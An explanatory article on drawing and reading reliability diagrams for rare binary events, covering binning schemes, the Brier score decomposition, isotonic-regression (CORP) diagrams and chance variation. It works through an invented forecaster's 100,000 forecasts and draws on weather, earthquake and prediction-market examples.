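# Reliability diagrams for rare binary events: binning, weighted regression lines and what R-squared says about calibration

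## What does a reliability diagram show, and what changes when the event is rare?

A reliability diagram is a graph that compares probability forecasts with what happened. It applies to binary events, which either happen or do not, such as rain at an airport tomorrow or a default on a loan. The forecaster gives each case a probability between 0 and 1. A single outcome is weak evidence about whether that probability was right, because an event with a 20% chance will sometimes happen and usually will not. A large group is much better evidence. If a forecaster has given 20% to a thousand cases, the event should have happened in about 200 of them.

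Forecasts are calibrated, or "reliable" in meteorologists' terms, if for each distinct probability the forecaster uses, the share of cases in which the event happened equals that probability (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021, *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*). To draw a reliability diagram, an analyst groups forecasts with similar probabilities into bins, then calculates each bin's mean forecast, f, and its observed frequency, o, which is the share of its cases in which the event happened. Each bin becomes a point with f on the horizontal axis and o on the vertical. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, where o = f. Some analysts plot the bin's midpoint instead of f, but the two can differ substantially when bins have unequal widths, which is why *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* (2026) uses the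 mean.

Reliability diagrams come from weather forecasting. The paper usually cited is *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977), which concluded from American forecasting programmes that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities. Wilks cites it in *An Extension of the Reliability Diagram for 3-Category Probability Forecasts* and calls the diagram by far the most commonly used graphic for diagnosing forecasts. The plots themselves are older. Diemer reproduced several in *Some Notes on Probability Forecasting* (1965), written for the US Weather Bureau while it was considering whether to give the public rain probabilities. One shows forecasts that instructors at MIT made in 1955 and 1956, and another shows those of the Salt Lake City forecasters from 1960 to 1964. The Salt Lake City forecasts were most reliable at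 20% and below. Higher forecasts overstated the chance of rain, by an amount that grew with the probability.

### A diagram with five points

In an invented example, forecaster A makes 100,000 forecasts of a rare event using only five probabilities. Each probability gets its own bin, so there is no need to choose bins, which is difficult when forecasts take many values.

| Bin | Forecasts (n) | Forecast probability (f) | Events expected (n × f) | Events observed | Observed frequency (o) |
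|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 0.1% | 80 | 80 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 15,000 | 1% | 150 | 150 | 1% |
| 3 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 200 | 5% |
| 4 | 800 | 20% | 160 | 160 | 20% |
| 5 | 200 | 40% | 80 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 100,000 | 0.67% (mean) | 670 | 670 | 0.67% |

The event happened in 670 of the 100,000 cases, so the base rate, written ō, is 0.67%. All five points lie exactly on the diagonal, so A is calibrated. In a real diagram, chance moves the points off the line even when the forecaster is calibrated.

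A point below the diagonal means the forecast probabilities were too high, which is called overforecasting. If only 50 of the 200 cases in A's top bin had been events, the point would sit at a height of 25%, well below A's forecast of 40%. With 110 events it would sit at 55%, above the diagonal, and A would have been underforecasting. METviewer's *Reliability Plots*, a page of documentation for forecast-verification software, has an example with a base rate of about 5%, in which forecasts of 55% came true closer to 35% of the time. The slope in that example is much lower than the diagonal's. Wilks interprets a curve flatter than the diagonal as overconfidence, with high probabilities too high and low ones too low, and a steeper curve as underconfidence.

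A's bin of 80,000 forecasts and its bin of 200 would each be one dot, and a dot's position does not show how many forecasts are behind it. Wilks therefore includes a second plot, of how often the forecaster used each probability, as part of the diagram. The Weather Bureau plots addressed this by printing the number of forecasts beside each point.

### Calibration and discrimination

If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.67% to each of 100,000 cases and 670 events occur, the diagram has one bin, and its point lies on the diagonal. The forecaster is calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which cases are more likely to have the event. According to *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026), such a forecaster "may be perfectly calibrated but useless" to someone whose best action depends on what will happen.

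A is more informative. Among the 1,000 cases to which A gave 20% or 40%, the event happened 240 times, a rate of 24%. Among the other 99,000 it happened 430 times, a rate of 0.43%. The ability to tell cases apart in this way is called discrimination, and it is separate from calibration. On the diagram, discrimination appears as the vertical spread of the points around the base rate, while calibration depends on their distance from the diagonal. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), the two are in tension because more informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated.

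### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

BS = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The sum runs over all N cases, and a lower score is better. Diemer used a small table to persuade forecasters that they could not improve their scores by misstating their probabilities. If rain falls on 30 days out of 100, a forecaster who says 30% each time scores 0.21. One who knows that 30% is right but says 40% each time scores 0.22. The penalty of 0.01 is the square of the difference between 0.40 and 0.30.

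The same arithmetic works in every bin. If all the forecasts in a bin equal f, the mean of (f − y)² over its cases is

(f − o)² + o(1 − o)

The first term is the squared vertical distance of the point from the diagonal. The second remains even when f is exactly right, because the outcomes are zeros and ones and the forecast lies between them. Averaged over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size, the second term comes to ō(1 − ō) less the spread of the observed frequencies around the base rate. The whole score is then

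BS = REL − RES + UNC

where, with the sums now running over bins,

REL = (1/N) Σ n(f − o)²

RES = (1/N) Σ n(o − ō)²

UNC = ō(1 − ō)

REL, RES and UNC stand for reliability, resolution and uncertainty, and the split goes back to a 1973 paper by Murphy. A large REL means poor reliability. *How to interpret a reliability table*, a training page for forecasters, describes REL as the mean squared vertical distance from the points to the diagonal, and RES as the mean squared distance from the points to the horizontal line at the base rate. UNC depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it.

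The three-part split of the Brier score is exact only if all forecasts in a bin are equal. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that otherwise two more terms are needed, the variance of the forecasts within each bin and their covariance with the outcomes. In their example of Pacific sea temperature forecasts, the three-part sum exceeded the true Brier score by up to 25% when they used few bins.

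Each of A's five bins holds a single forecast value, so the three parts are enough to compute the Brier score. REL is 0, UNC is 0.0067 × 0.9933 = 0.006655, and RES is 0.000711, which gives a Brier score of 0.005944. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has zero REL and zero RES, so its Brier score is UNC. A's skill relative to that forecaster is 0.000711 / 0.006655 = 0.107. Although A is perfectly calibrated, its score is only about a tenth lower than the base-rate forecaster's, because most of the events still fell in bins where A gave them a low probability. The top two bins hold 1% of the forecasts and account for 86% of RES.

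Skill is positive whenever RES exceeds REL, so a bin improves on the base-rate forecast if its point lies closer to the diagonal than to the horizontal line at the base rate. Forecasters call the boundary halfway between these two lines the no-skill line. In the METviewer example, the base rate is 5%, so the no-skill line is at about 30% for a forecast of 55%. The observed frequency was 35%, which means those forecasts were much too high but still better than always giving the base rate.

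A check of calibration alone can therefore rank forecasters badly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals and a forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope. One of the hundred is elected, so the calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. The event happened in 20% of the cases in the first group and in none in the second, and both points miss the diagonal. The Brier score does reward the better-informed forecaster, with 0.0085 against 0.0099: the loss in REL is 0.0005 and the gain in RES is 0.0019. (One conclave supplies one event, so the misses could easily be luck.)

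Calibration and resolution also vary separately in real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, over 92 days, using a version of the Brier score split in which an algorithm chooses the bins. Two statistical methods were almost equally well calibrated, with 0.018 and 0.017 for the counterpart of REL. The second distinguished wet days from dry ones far better, with 0.056 for the counterpart of RES against 0.030 for the first. The European weather centre's ensemble forecast had 0.066 for the counterpart of REL and 0.044 for that of RES, and its Brier score of 0.266 was worse than the 0.244 of a constant base-rate forecast.

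Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor resolution. If an event happens in 25% of the cases to which a forecaster gives 40%, an analyst can relabel those forecasts as 25%, and REL for that bin falls to zero, at least on past data. RES does not change, because the same cases stay grouped together. According to Zhu and Ebert, the main practical difference between reliability and resolution is that statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot improve resolution.

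### What rarity changes

A rare event changes how the diagram looks, though the definitions don't depend on the base rate. Of A's 100,000 forecasts, 99,000 are at 5% or below, in the lowest twentieth of the axis. On a diagram 10 centimetres wide, the first three points are 0.1, 1 and 5 millimetres from the left edge, and the remaining 95 millimetres contain only the other 1,000 forecasts. The forecasts at 5% or below account for 430 of the 670 events, nearly two thirds.

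An error in that corner can be very large as a ratio but almost invisible on the diagram. Suppose that A had given 0.5% instead of 0.1% to the 80,000 cases in the lowest bin. The forecasts would then imply 400 events, five times the 80 that happened, so the ratio of observed to expected events (the O/E ratio) would be 0.2. The point would lie only 0.4 millimetres below the diagonal, less than the width of many plotted dots. If A had instead given 50% rather than 40% to the 200 cases in the top bin, the forecasts would imply 100 events where 80 happened. The O/E ratio would be 0.8, much closer to 1, but the point would lie a centimetre below the diagonal.

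REL depends on the distance between the forecast probability and the observed frequency in each bin. The error in the top bin adds 0.000020 to REL, and the fivefold error in the lowest bin adds 0.000013, even though the lowest bin has 400 times as many forecasts.

Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, gives an extreme example in which an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000, one forecaster says it cannot happen, and another says 1 in 400. Most people would call the first forecast a failure and the second a fair attempt. But the first has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score on average, because 0 is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson concludes that meteorologists should replace the Brier score with one based on likelihood, the probability that the forecasts assigned to what happened. The example doesn't require going that far, because a forecaster who gave the true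 1 in 1,000 would have a better expected Brier score than either. It does show that squared distance is a poor guide to which of two wrong forecasts of a rare event is more dangerous.

Rarity also pushes Brier scores towards zero, for good and bad forecasts alike. Giving all 100,000 cases a probability of zero would score 0.0067, always giving the base rate scores 0.006655, and A scores 0.005944. All three look very good on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is best. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, lists the belief that a low score indicates good calibration as a common error in clinical research, and warns against comparing scores between data sets with different event rates.

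Averaging scores over a mix of common and rare events causes the same problem. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 questions, half with a 50% base rate and half with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but only matches the base rate on the rest scores about 0.125. Another forecaster, who only matches the base rate on the rare events but improves modestly on the common ones, from 0.25 to 0.15, gets the better score of about 0.10.

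## How should forecasts of a rare event be grouped into bins?

Forecaster A gave only five different probabilities, so the analyst didn't have to choose bins. But a statistical model may give every case a different probability, leaving no group of identical forecasts large enough for a meaningful observed frequency. The analyst then has to group similar forecasts, as Gaggioli, Holliday and Knox (2011) did for earthquakes in *Testing earthquake forecasts using reliability diagrams*.

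Narrow bins hold few events, so chance can move their points a long way. Wide bins are less affected by chance, but they average different forecasts together, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Tygert (2020) says in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* that no setting is perfect, because fewer bins give more certain estimates but make miscalibration harder to detect. A rare event makes the compromise harder because the forecasts are so unevenly spread. The table shows how four schemes would group A's 100,000 forecasts.

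| Scheme | Forecasts in bin | Mean forecast | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal-width bins (seven empty) | 99,000 | 0.43% | 430 |
| | 800 | 20% | 160 |
| | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Ten equal-count bins | 10,000 in each of eight bins | 0.1% | about 10 in each |
| | 10,000 | 1% | about 100 |
| | 10,000 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| Logarithmic bins, edges at 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% and 30% | 80,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
| | 15,000 | 1% | 150 |
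| | 4,800 | 7.5% | 360 |
| | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| At least 100 expected events per bin | 95,000 | 0.24% | 230 |
| | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| | 1,000 | 24% | 240 |

### Equal width and equal count

Equal-width bins are the usual choice. NOAA's *Probability Verification*, a plotting tool from the US weather agency, uses ten bins of 10 percentage points each. For A, that scheme puts 99% of the forecasts and 64% of the events in one bin.

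Such a point can lie on the diagonal even when the forecasts behind it are badly wrong. Suppose another forecaster gives 0.2% to the 80,000 cases where A gives 0.1%, and 3% to the 4,000 cases where A gives 5%. This forecaster expects 160 events among the 80,000 cases, but only 80 happened, and 120 among the 4,000, but 200 happened. Adding the 150 events expected at 1% brings the total for the bin to 430, the same as the number that occurred.

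Separating low forecasts takes many equal-width bins. With twenty, the forecasts of 0.1% and 1% still share a bin. They separate only when the bins are no more than 1 point wide, and then 95 of the 100 bins are empty. Bins that narrow also hold too few forecasts at the top of the scale. If A's 200 highest forecasts were spread evenly from 30% to 50%, each bin there would hold ten. *How to interpret a reliability table* suggests widening the upper bins to get more cases into each, but a rare event also needs much narrower bins at the bottom.

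Equal-count bins adapt to the distribution of the forecasts, and Tygert points out that they should give every point roughly the same uncertainty. In one of Tygert's simulations, with 100 forecasts that were denser near zero, they gave more reliable estimates than equal-width bins. But they work badly for A, because eight of the ten bins contain only forecasts of 0.1% and the last mixes everything from 1% to 40%. The diagram therefore can't show whether A's 20% and 40% forecasts were right. The bins also contain very different numbers of events, with about ten in each of eight bins and 490 in another.

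Dimitriadis and colleagues found that equal-count diagrams are still unstable, typically because forecasts with the same value fall on both sides of a break between bins. In A's data, 80,000 cases are tied, and the bin each one goes into depends on the order in which the software lists them. If it listed the events first, one bin would have all 80 events and an observed frequency of 0.8%, and the other seven bins of tied cases would have none. An analyst can keep ties together, but then the counts are no longer equal. A's bins would have 80,000, 15,000 and 5,000 forecasts, and the last would still mix forecasts of 5%, 20% and 40%.

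Ties also matter for equal-width bins when forecasters favour a round number. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) describes thunderstorm forecasts that meteorologists often raised to exactly 30%. The 30–40% histogram bin, which included 30% but not 40%, was much fuller for these forecasts than for the automated forecast. If the bins had included their upper edge instead, the forecasts of exactly 30% would have fallen into the bin below.

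### Logarithmic spacing

Logarithmic bins have edges spaced by a constant ratio. In the table, each bin covers a factor of ten, except the last, which ends at 100%. A's forecasts of 0.1% and 1% fall in separate bins, and only the 5% and 20% forecasts share a bin. Extra edges at 0.1%, 1% and 10% would separate all five values.

The axes can use the same logarithmic spacing. If they run from 0.01% to 100% on a diagram 10 centimetres wide, A's points are 2.5, 5, 6.7, 8.3 and 9 centimetres from the left edge. A point's vertical distance from the diagonal then depends on its O/E ratio. Forecasting 0.5% instead of 0.1% in the lowest bin puts the point about 17 millimetres below the diagonal, compared with 0.4 millimetres on ordinary axes. Forecasting 50% instead of 40% in the top bin puts it 2.4 millimetres below, compared with 10 millimetres.

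A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so a bin without events is missing from the diagram, and forecasts of exactly 0% need separate treatment. Such forecasts are common when the probability comes from an ensemble, which is a set of model runs. The forecast is the share of runs in which the event occurs. An ensemble of 20 runs can produce only 21 probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points, and *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) uses those 21 values as its bins. Logarithmic bins would not help there, because the ensemble has no forecasts between 0% and 5%.

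### A minimum number of expected events

Bins with too few events are noisy, so an analyst can set a minimum expected number of events per bin. The analyst starts with the highest forecasts and works down, adding up the probabilities to get the expected number of events, and closes the bin when the sum reaches the minimum. Tied forecasts stay in the same bin. With a minimum of 50, A keeps all five bins, since the smallest expectation is 80 events. With a minimum of 100, the 40% forecasts must join the 20% forecasts, and the 0.1% forecasts must join the 1% forecasts.

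Requiring a minimum number of forecasts in each bin works poorly when the event is rare, because the same number of forecasts brings far fewer events at low probabilities. A hundred forecasts of 40% should bring about 40 events, but a hundred forecasts of 0.1% will usually bring none. *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created From Hourly Probabilities* (2026) uses a minimum of this kind, leaving out any bin with five or fewer cases when it resamples its data to estimate uncertainty.

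The minimum number of events per bin should apply to expected events, not observed ones. An analyst who closes each bin as soon as enough events have occurred always ends the bin on an event, which raises its observed frequency. Expected events depend only on the forecasts, so outcomes can't affect where the bins end.

This rule can fail badly when a forecaster's low probabilities are much too low. Suppose someone gives 0.01% to the 80,000 cases in which the event has a 0.1% chance. The forecasts imply 8 events, so a minimum of 50 expected events per bin would join these cases to the 15,000 forecasts of 1%. The joined bin has 158 expected events and 230 observed, an O/E ratio of 1.5, while the ratio among the 80,000 cases alone is 10. Those cases fall below the minimum only because their forecasts are too low. Limiting how far apart the forecasts in a bin can be, such as to a factor of ten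 between the highest and the lowest, would keep the two groups separate.

### Why the point belongs at the mean forecast

Whatever the binning scheme, the analyst must decide where on the horizontal axis to plot each bin's point. If the forecasts are calibrated, the expected number of events in a bin is the sum of its forecast probabilities, so dividing by the number of cases shows that the expected observed frequency equals the mean forecast. A calibrated forecaster's points therefore lie on the diagonal, apart from chance, if they are plotted at the mean forecast. Plotting them at the bin's midpoint gives the same result only if the mean forecast equals the midpoint.

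Forecasts of a rare event rarely average near the midpoint of their bin, because they crowd towards the lower edge. In A's first equal-width bin, the mean forecast and the observed frequency are both 0.43%, but the midpoint is 5%. If A's point were plotted at the midpoint, it would lie far below the diagonal, and A would appear to overforecast by a factor of more than 11. Using the midpoint to calculate REL as well would give 0.0021 from this bin alone, a third of A's Brier score, though A's true REL is zero.

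Bin midpoints may also have distorted a 2026 analysis of Polymarket, a prediction market whose prices traders read as probabilities. The analysis grouped 7,661 resolved yes-or-no questions by price into bins of 0–5%, 5–15% and so on up to 95–100%, and compared how often the answer was yes with an expected rate for each bin. A commenter pointed out that the expected rates assumed prices were spread evenly, or at least symmetrically, around the middle of each bin. The commenter recommended using the average price instead, and suspected that the midpoints explained the apparent errors near 0% and 100%. This is plausible. If the questions in the lowest bin had an average price of 0.5% and the prices were perfectly calibrated, 0.5% of those questions would resolve yes, and comparing that rate with the midpoint of 2.5% would make the prices look five times too high.

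Using a bin's midpoint in place of its mean forecast can't explain every gap, because the two differ by at most half the bin's width. In the Polymarket bin from 65% to 75%, 96.5% of the questions resolved yes, which is more than 26 points above the midpoint. The choice of midpoint could account for at most 5 of those points. But the bin had only 29 questions.

### A rule for merging bins

The revised text of *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations*, which first appeared in January 2026, combines several of these ideas in one rule. The events are radar echoes above a given strength, and the strongest are rare. The rule has five parts:

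1. The analyst sorts the forecasts into 101 fine bins, about one for each percentage point. Where forecasts are plentiful, as they are near zero, the bins can stay this narrow.
2. Neighbouring fine bins merge until they reach a target population. Bins therefore widen where forecasts are scarce.
3. No merged bin may be wider than 0.1. Without this cap, a thinly populated stretch could turn into one bin running from, say, 30% to 90%, and its point would describe none of the forecasts in it.
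4. Each bin needs a minimum number of forecasts. The cap makes this necessary, because it can stop a bin from growing when it has only a handful of cases.
5. The point goes at the mean forecast, not the midpoint.

The paper gives no numbers for the target or the minimum. If, for example, the target were 1,000 forecasts and the minimum 100, A would keep all five points. The 800 forecasts of 20% fall short of the target, but the cap keeps them separate from the 200 forecasts of 40%. Without the cap, the two groups would become one point at 24%. With the cap and a minimum of 500, the diagram would omit the 40% forecasts.

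The rule needs some changes for an event as rare as A's. The fine bins are too coarse at the bottom, since forecasts ranging from 0.02% to 0.5% would all fall in a single bin. The minimum is also a number of forecasts, so a bin near zero can meet it with very few events. Using fine bins with logarithmic edges, a minimum number of expected events per bin and a cap on the ratio between forecasts in a bin would fix both problems and keep the structure of the rule.

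### What happens when the number of bins changes

A small change in the bins can make a diagram look quite different. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted the same 92 rainfall forecasts for Niamey, from a statistically corrected version of the European ensemble, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three drastically different diagrams. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of their paper, points to a sharp upward spike at a forecast of about 25% in the 10-bin diagram.

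This is unsurprising, because changing the number of bins changes which forecasts are grouped together. With 10 bins, a forecast of 25% shares a bin with those between 20% and 30%. With 9 bins the limits are 22% and 33%, and with 11 they are 18% and 27%. The average bin has only nine or ten forecasts, so one extra event raises its observed frequency by about 11 percentage points. Rain at Niamey was common in those months, with a base rate not far from one half. For an event with A's base rate, the expected number of events among 92 forecasts would be 0.6.

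*Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) also warns that observed frequencies can be sensitive to bin width, especially in small data sets. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, a large data set does not fully protect against this. For a rare event, the upper part of the diagram may contain few forecasts even when the whole data set is large, as it does for A. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006), which introduced consistency bars to show how far chance can move a point, lists binning among the main reasons why the diagrams are hard to interpret.

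Tygert's simplest advice is to draw the diagram with different numbers of bins and see which features appear every time. Tygert also proposes a plot without bins. The analyst sorts the cases by forecast, keeps a running sum of outcome minus forecast, divides it by the total number of cases, and plots it against the share of cases covered so far. The curve is roughly flat where the forecasts are calibrated, and elsewhere its slope equals the observed frequency minus the forecast.

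This plot would show the errors of the forecaster whose errors cancelled in the equal-width bin. The curve would fall by 0.0008 over the first 80% of the cases, where the forecasts were 0.2% and the observed frequency was 0.1%. It would stay flat through the forecasts of 1%, then rise by 0.0008 over the next 4% of the cases, where the forecasts were 3% and the observed frequency was 5%. The drawback for rare events is that A's forecasts of 20% and 40% occupy only the last 1% of the axis.

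### The CORP diagram

CORP keeps the reliability diagram but leaves the choice of bins to an algorithm. Dimitriadis and colleagues, who proposed it, chose the name for its properties: consistent, optimally binned, reproducible, and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The only assumption is that the true frequency of the event never falls as the forecast rises. Among all curves z(p) that never fall, the method finds the one that minimises

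Σ (y − z(p))²

with p and y as in the Brier score. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, published in 1955, solves it in a time proportional to the number of forecasts, as *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) explains.

The algorithm sorts the forecast values in rising order and starts with each in its own bin. Whenever a bin has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two, then compares the pooled bin with the one before it in the same way. The table shows this for ten invented forecasts.

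| Forecast | Outcome | After the 5% case | After the 15% case | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3% | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 5% | 0 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 8% | 1 | 1 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outcome first drops from 1 to 0 between the forecasts of 3% and 5%, so the algorithm pools them at 1/2. It then pools the 8% and 10% cases, also at 1/2, and keeps the two bins separate because the second is not lower than the first. The 15% case has an outcome of 0 and lowers that bin to 1/3. This is below the 1/2 before it, so all five cases merge at 2/5. The 20% case lowers the merged bin to 2/6, or 1/3. The last two cases have higher outcomes and need no pooling. The result is three bins, covering forecasts of 1–2%, 3–20% and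 40–60%.

A CORP diagram plots these final values against the original forecasts. Each flat stretch is a bin, and its height is the bin's observed frequency. The uncorrected European ensemble at Niamey has 52 members. The algorithm grouped its forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (17% to 38%) into one bin, with an observed frequency of 12.5%, and those from 21/52 to 42/52 (40% to 81%) into another, at 48.1%. Both stretches lie mostly below the diagonal. The diagram does not show the number of forecasts, so *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* adds a histogram with ten equal bins to its CORP diagrams.

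For A, CORP gives the same five points as before, because the observed frequencies already rise with the forecasts and tied forecasts always stay together. It would also separate the cancelling errors that one wide bin hid. Any analyst who runs it on the same data gets the same diagram. The recalibrated probabilities have the best Brier score on those data of any curve that never falls, and Dimitriadis and colleagues use them to split the score into its parts.

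In simulations with known true frequencies, Dimitriadis and colleagues compared CORP with 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins and with equal-count bins whose number grew with the sample size. CORP had the smallest mean squared error in almost every setting. Its advantage was greatest when the forecasts took many values and were unevenly distributed, as they usually are for rare events. A very small number of bins did slightly better only when the true frequency hardly changed with the forecast.

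### CORP when there are very few events

The simulations did not cover the case of a handful of events among thousands of forecasts, where the algorithm behaves less well. Suppose a model gives 10,000 different probabilities and three events happen, in the cases ranked 4,000th, 9,000th and 9,990th from the bottom. Pooling leaves four bins:

| Bin | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
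| Lowest | 3,999 | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% |
| Third | 990 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Highest | 11 | 1 | 9.1% |

Every bin except the lowest begins with an event, because the curve can rise only where an event occurs. If all the forecasts differ, three events therefore give at most four bins. The breaks depend on the outcomes, which causes the same bias as closing a bin on an observed event. The top bin has a frequency of 9.1% because its one event had the 11th-highest forecast. The frequency would have been 50% if that event had the second-highest forecast, and 100% if it had the highest.

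*Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) describes this pattern at both ends of the curve, with a first bin at 0 and a last bin at 1. If an analyst uses the curve to correct later forecasts, some cases get a probability of exactly zero. If the event then occurs in one of them, the logarithmic score, which is based on the log of the probability given to the actual outcome, becomes infinite. Wüthrich's guide for insurers, *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), makes the same criticism of the ends and adds that the bins become crude when the forecasts carry only a weak signal. The ends matter because probabilities close to zero or one are often the ones of most interest, as *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (2022) notes.

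*Isotonic Recalibration under a Low Signal-to-Noise Ratio* (2023) deals with the problem by manually merging the lowest or highest bin with its neighbour when its estimate looks unreliable. A test on data kept out of the fit would be more rigorous, according to the paper. In the example with three events, merging the top two bins would replace 0.1% and 9.1% with a single frequency of 0.2% for 1,001 forecasts. The top estimate then depends on the analyst's judgement, which CORP was designed to avoid. With so few events, it may be better to choose the bins from the forecasts alone, requiring a minimum number of expected events in each, and to draw the CORP curve as a check.

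## How far can a point lie from the diagonal by chance?

Even with well-chosen bins, a second set of 100,000 forecasts from A would not put all five points exactly on the diagonal. The size of the misses follows from the arithmetic of a single case. If an event has probability p, its outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of the outcome, which is its mean squared distance from p, is

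p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent cases add up, so the number of events among n such cases has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of events by n gives the observed frequency, and divides the variance by n². The standard error of the observed frequency is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the expected number of events in a bin is more than a handful, the bin's observed frequency will fall within 1.96 standard errors of p about 95% of the time.

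For a rare event, what matters is mainly the size of the error relative to p. Dividing the standard error by p gives √((1 − p)/(np)), which is approximately 1/√(np) when p is small. The relative error then depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of events in the bin, and a relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected events. At a probability of 0.1%, that means about 100,000 forecasts, as many as A made in total. At 40%, the exact formula gives 150 forecasts.

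A's lowest and highest bins each have 80 expected events, so chance affects them to a similar degree, although one has 400 times as many forecasts as the other.

| Forecast | Forecasts | Events expected | 95% range of events | 95% range of observed frequency | Height of the range on a 10 cm axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | 80 | 62 to 98 | 0.078% to 0.122% | 0.04 mm |
| 1% | 15,000 | 150 | 126 to 174 | 0.84% to 1.16% | 0.3 mm |
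| 5% | 4,000 | 200 | 173 to 227 | 4.3% to 5.7% | 1.4 mm |
| 20% | 800 | 160 | 138 to 182 | 17% to 23% | 5.5 mm |
| 40% | 200 | 80 | 66 to 94 | 33% to 47% | 14 mm |

On linear axes, the range for the lowest bin is too small to see, while the range for the highest is more than a centimetre tall. On logarithmic axes from 0.01% to 100%, they are 4.8 and 3.7 millimetres tall.

Of the two invented errors from the first section, the one in the lowest bin was almost invisible on the diagram, but it is much stronger evidence of miscalibration. If the 0.5% forecasts in that bin were calibrated, 400 events would be expected, with a standard error of 20, so the 80 that happened are 16 standard errors short. The 50% forecasts in the top bin missed by far more on the diagram, but their 80 events are only 2.8 standard errors short of the expected 100, which is still fairly strong evidence.

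Each 95% range applies to a single bin. If A is calibrated and the bins are independent, the chance that at least one of the five points falls outside its range is about 23%. With ten bins it is about 40%, so one point outside its range is weak evidence of miscalibration.

### A data set one hundredth the size

If A had made only 1,000 forecasts in the same proportions, the bins would hold 800, 150, 40, 8 and 2 forecasts. The expected number of events in the lowest bin would be 0.8, and the chance of none would be 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 45%. One event would give an observed frequency of 0.125%, and two would give 0.25%, so the point cannot land on 0.1%. In the highest bin, which would hold two forecasts of 40%, the observed frequency can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, with chances of 36%, 48% and 16%.

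The rule of 1.96 standard errors also fails for the lowest bin, where it gives a range of −1 to 2.6 events. The binomial distribution gives a range of 0 to 3 events, which is too wide to detect large errors. If the true frequency were 0.3%, three times the forecast, the bin would still have three events or fewer 78% of the time. Wider bins don't help much. With all 1,000 forecasts in one bin, A's forecasts would imply 6.7 events, with a standard error of about 36%.

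A bin without events sets an upper limit on the true frequency. The chance of no events in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Any higher frequency would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients, as a caution when a report gives a complication rate of zero. For the 800 forecasts the limit is 0.375%, nearly four times A's forecast, so an empty bin there is almost no evidence against A. An empty bin contradicts a forecast of 0.1% only if it holds at least 3,000 forecasts, enough for three expected events.

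### Consistency bars

The table above was easy to calculate because every forecast in a bin is the same. Bröcker and Smith proposed a simulation that works for any forecasts and any method of binning. It shows how much the diagram would vary if the forecasts were calibrated:

1. The analyst draws N forecasts at random from the original N, putting each one back after drawing it. Some forecasts therefore appear several times and others not at all.
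2. For each drawn forecast p, the computer generates an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The artificial data are calibrated by construction.
3. The analyst sorts the artificial cases into the same bins as the real ones and calculates each bin's observed frequency.
4. After many repetitions, each bin has a list of frequencies. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of that list are the ends of its consistency bar.

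The analyst draws the bar across the diagonal at the bin's mean forecast. A point outside its bar is further from the diagonal than chance would usually put it. The calculation doesn't use the real outcomes, so an analyst could draw the bars before any outcomes were known. The solar-flare diagrams in *Reliable Probability Forecast of Solar Flares* (2020) have 95% bars of this kind.

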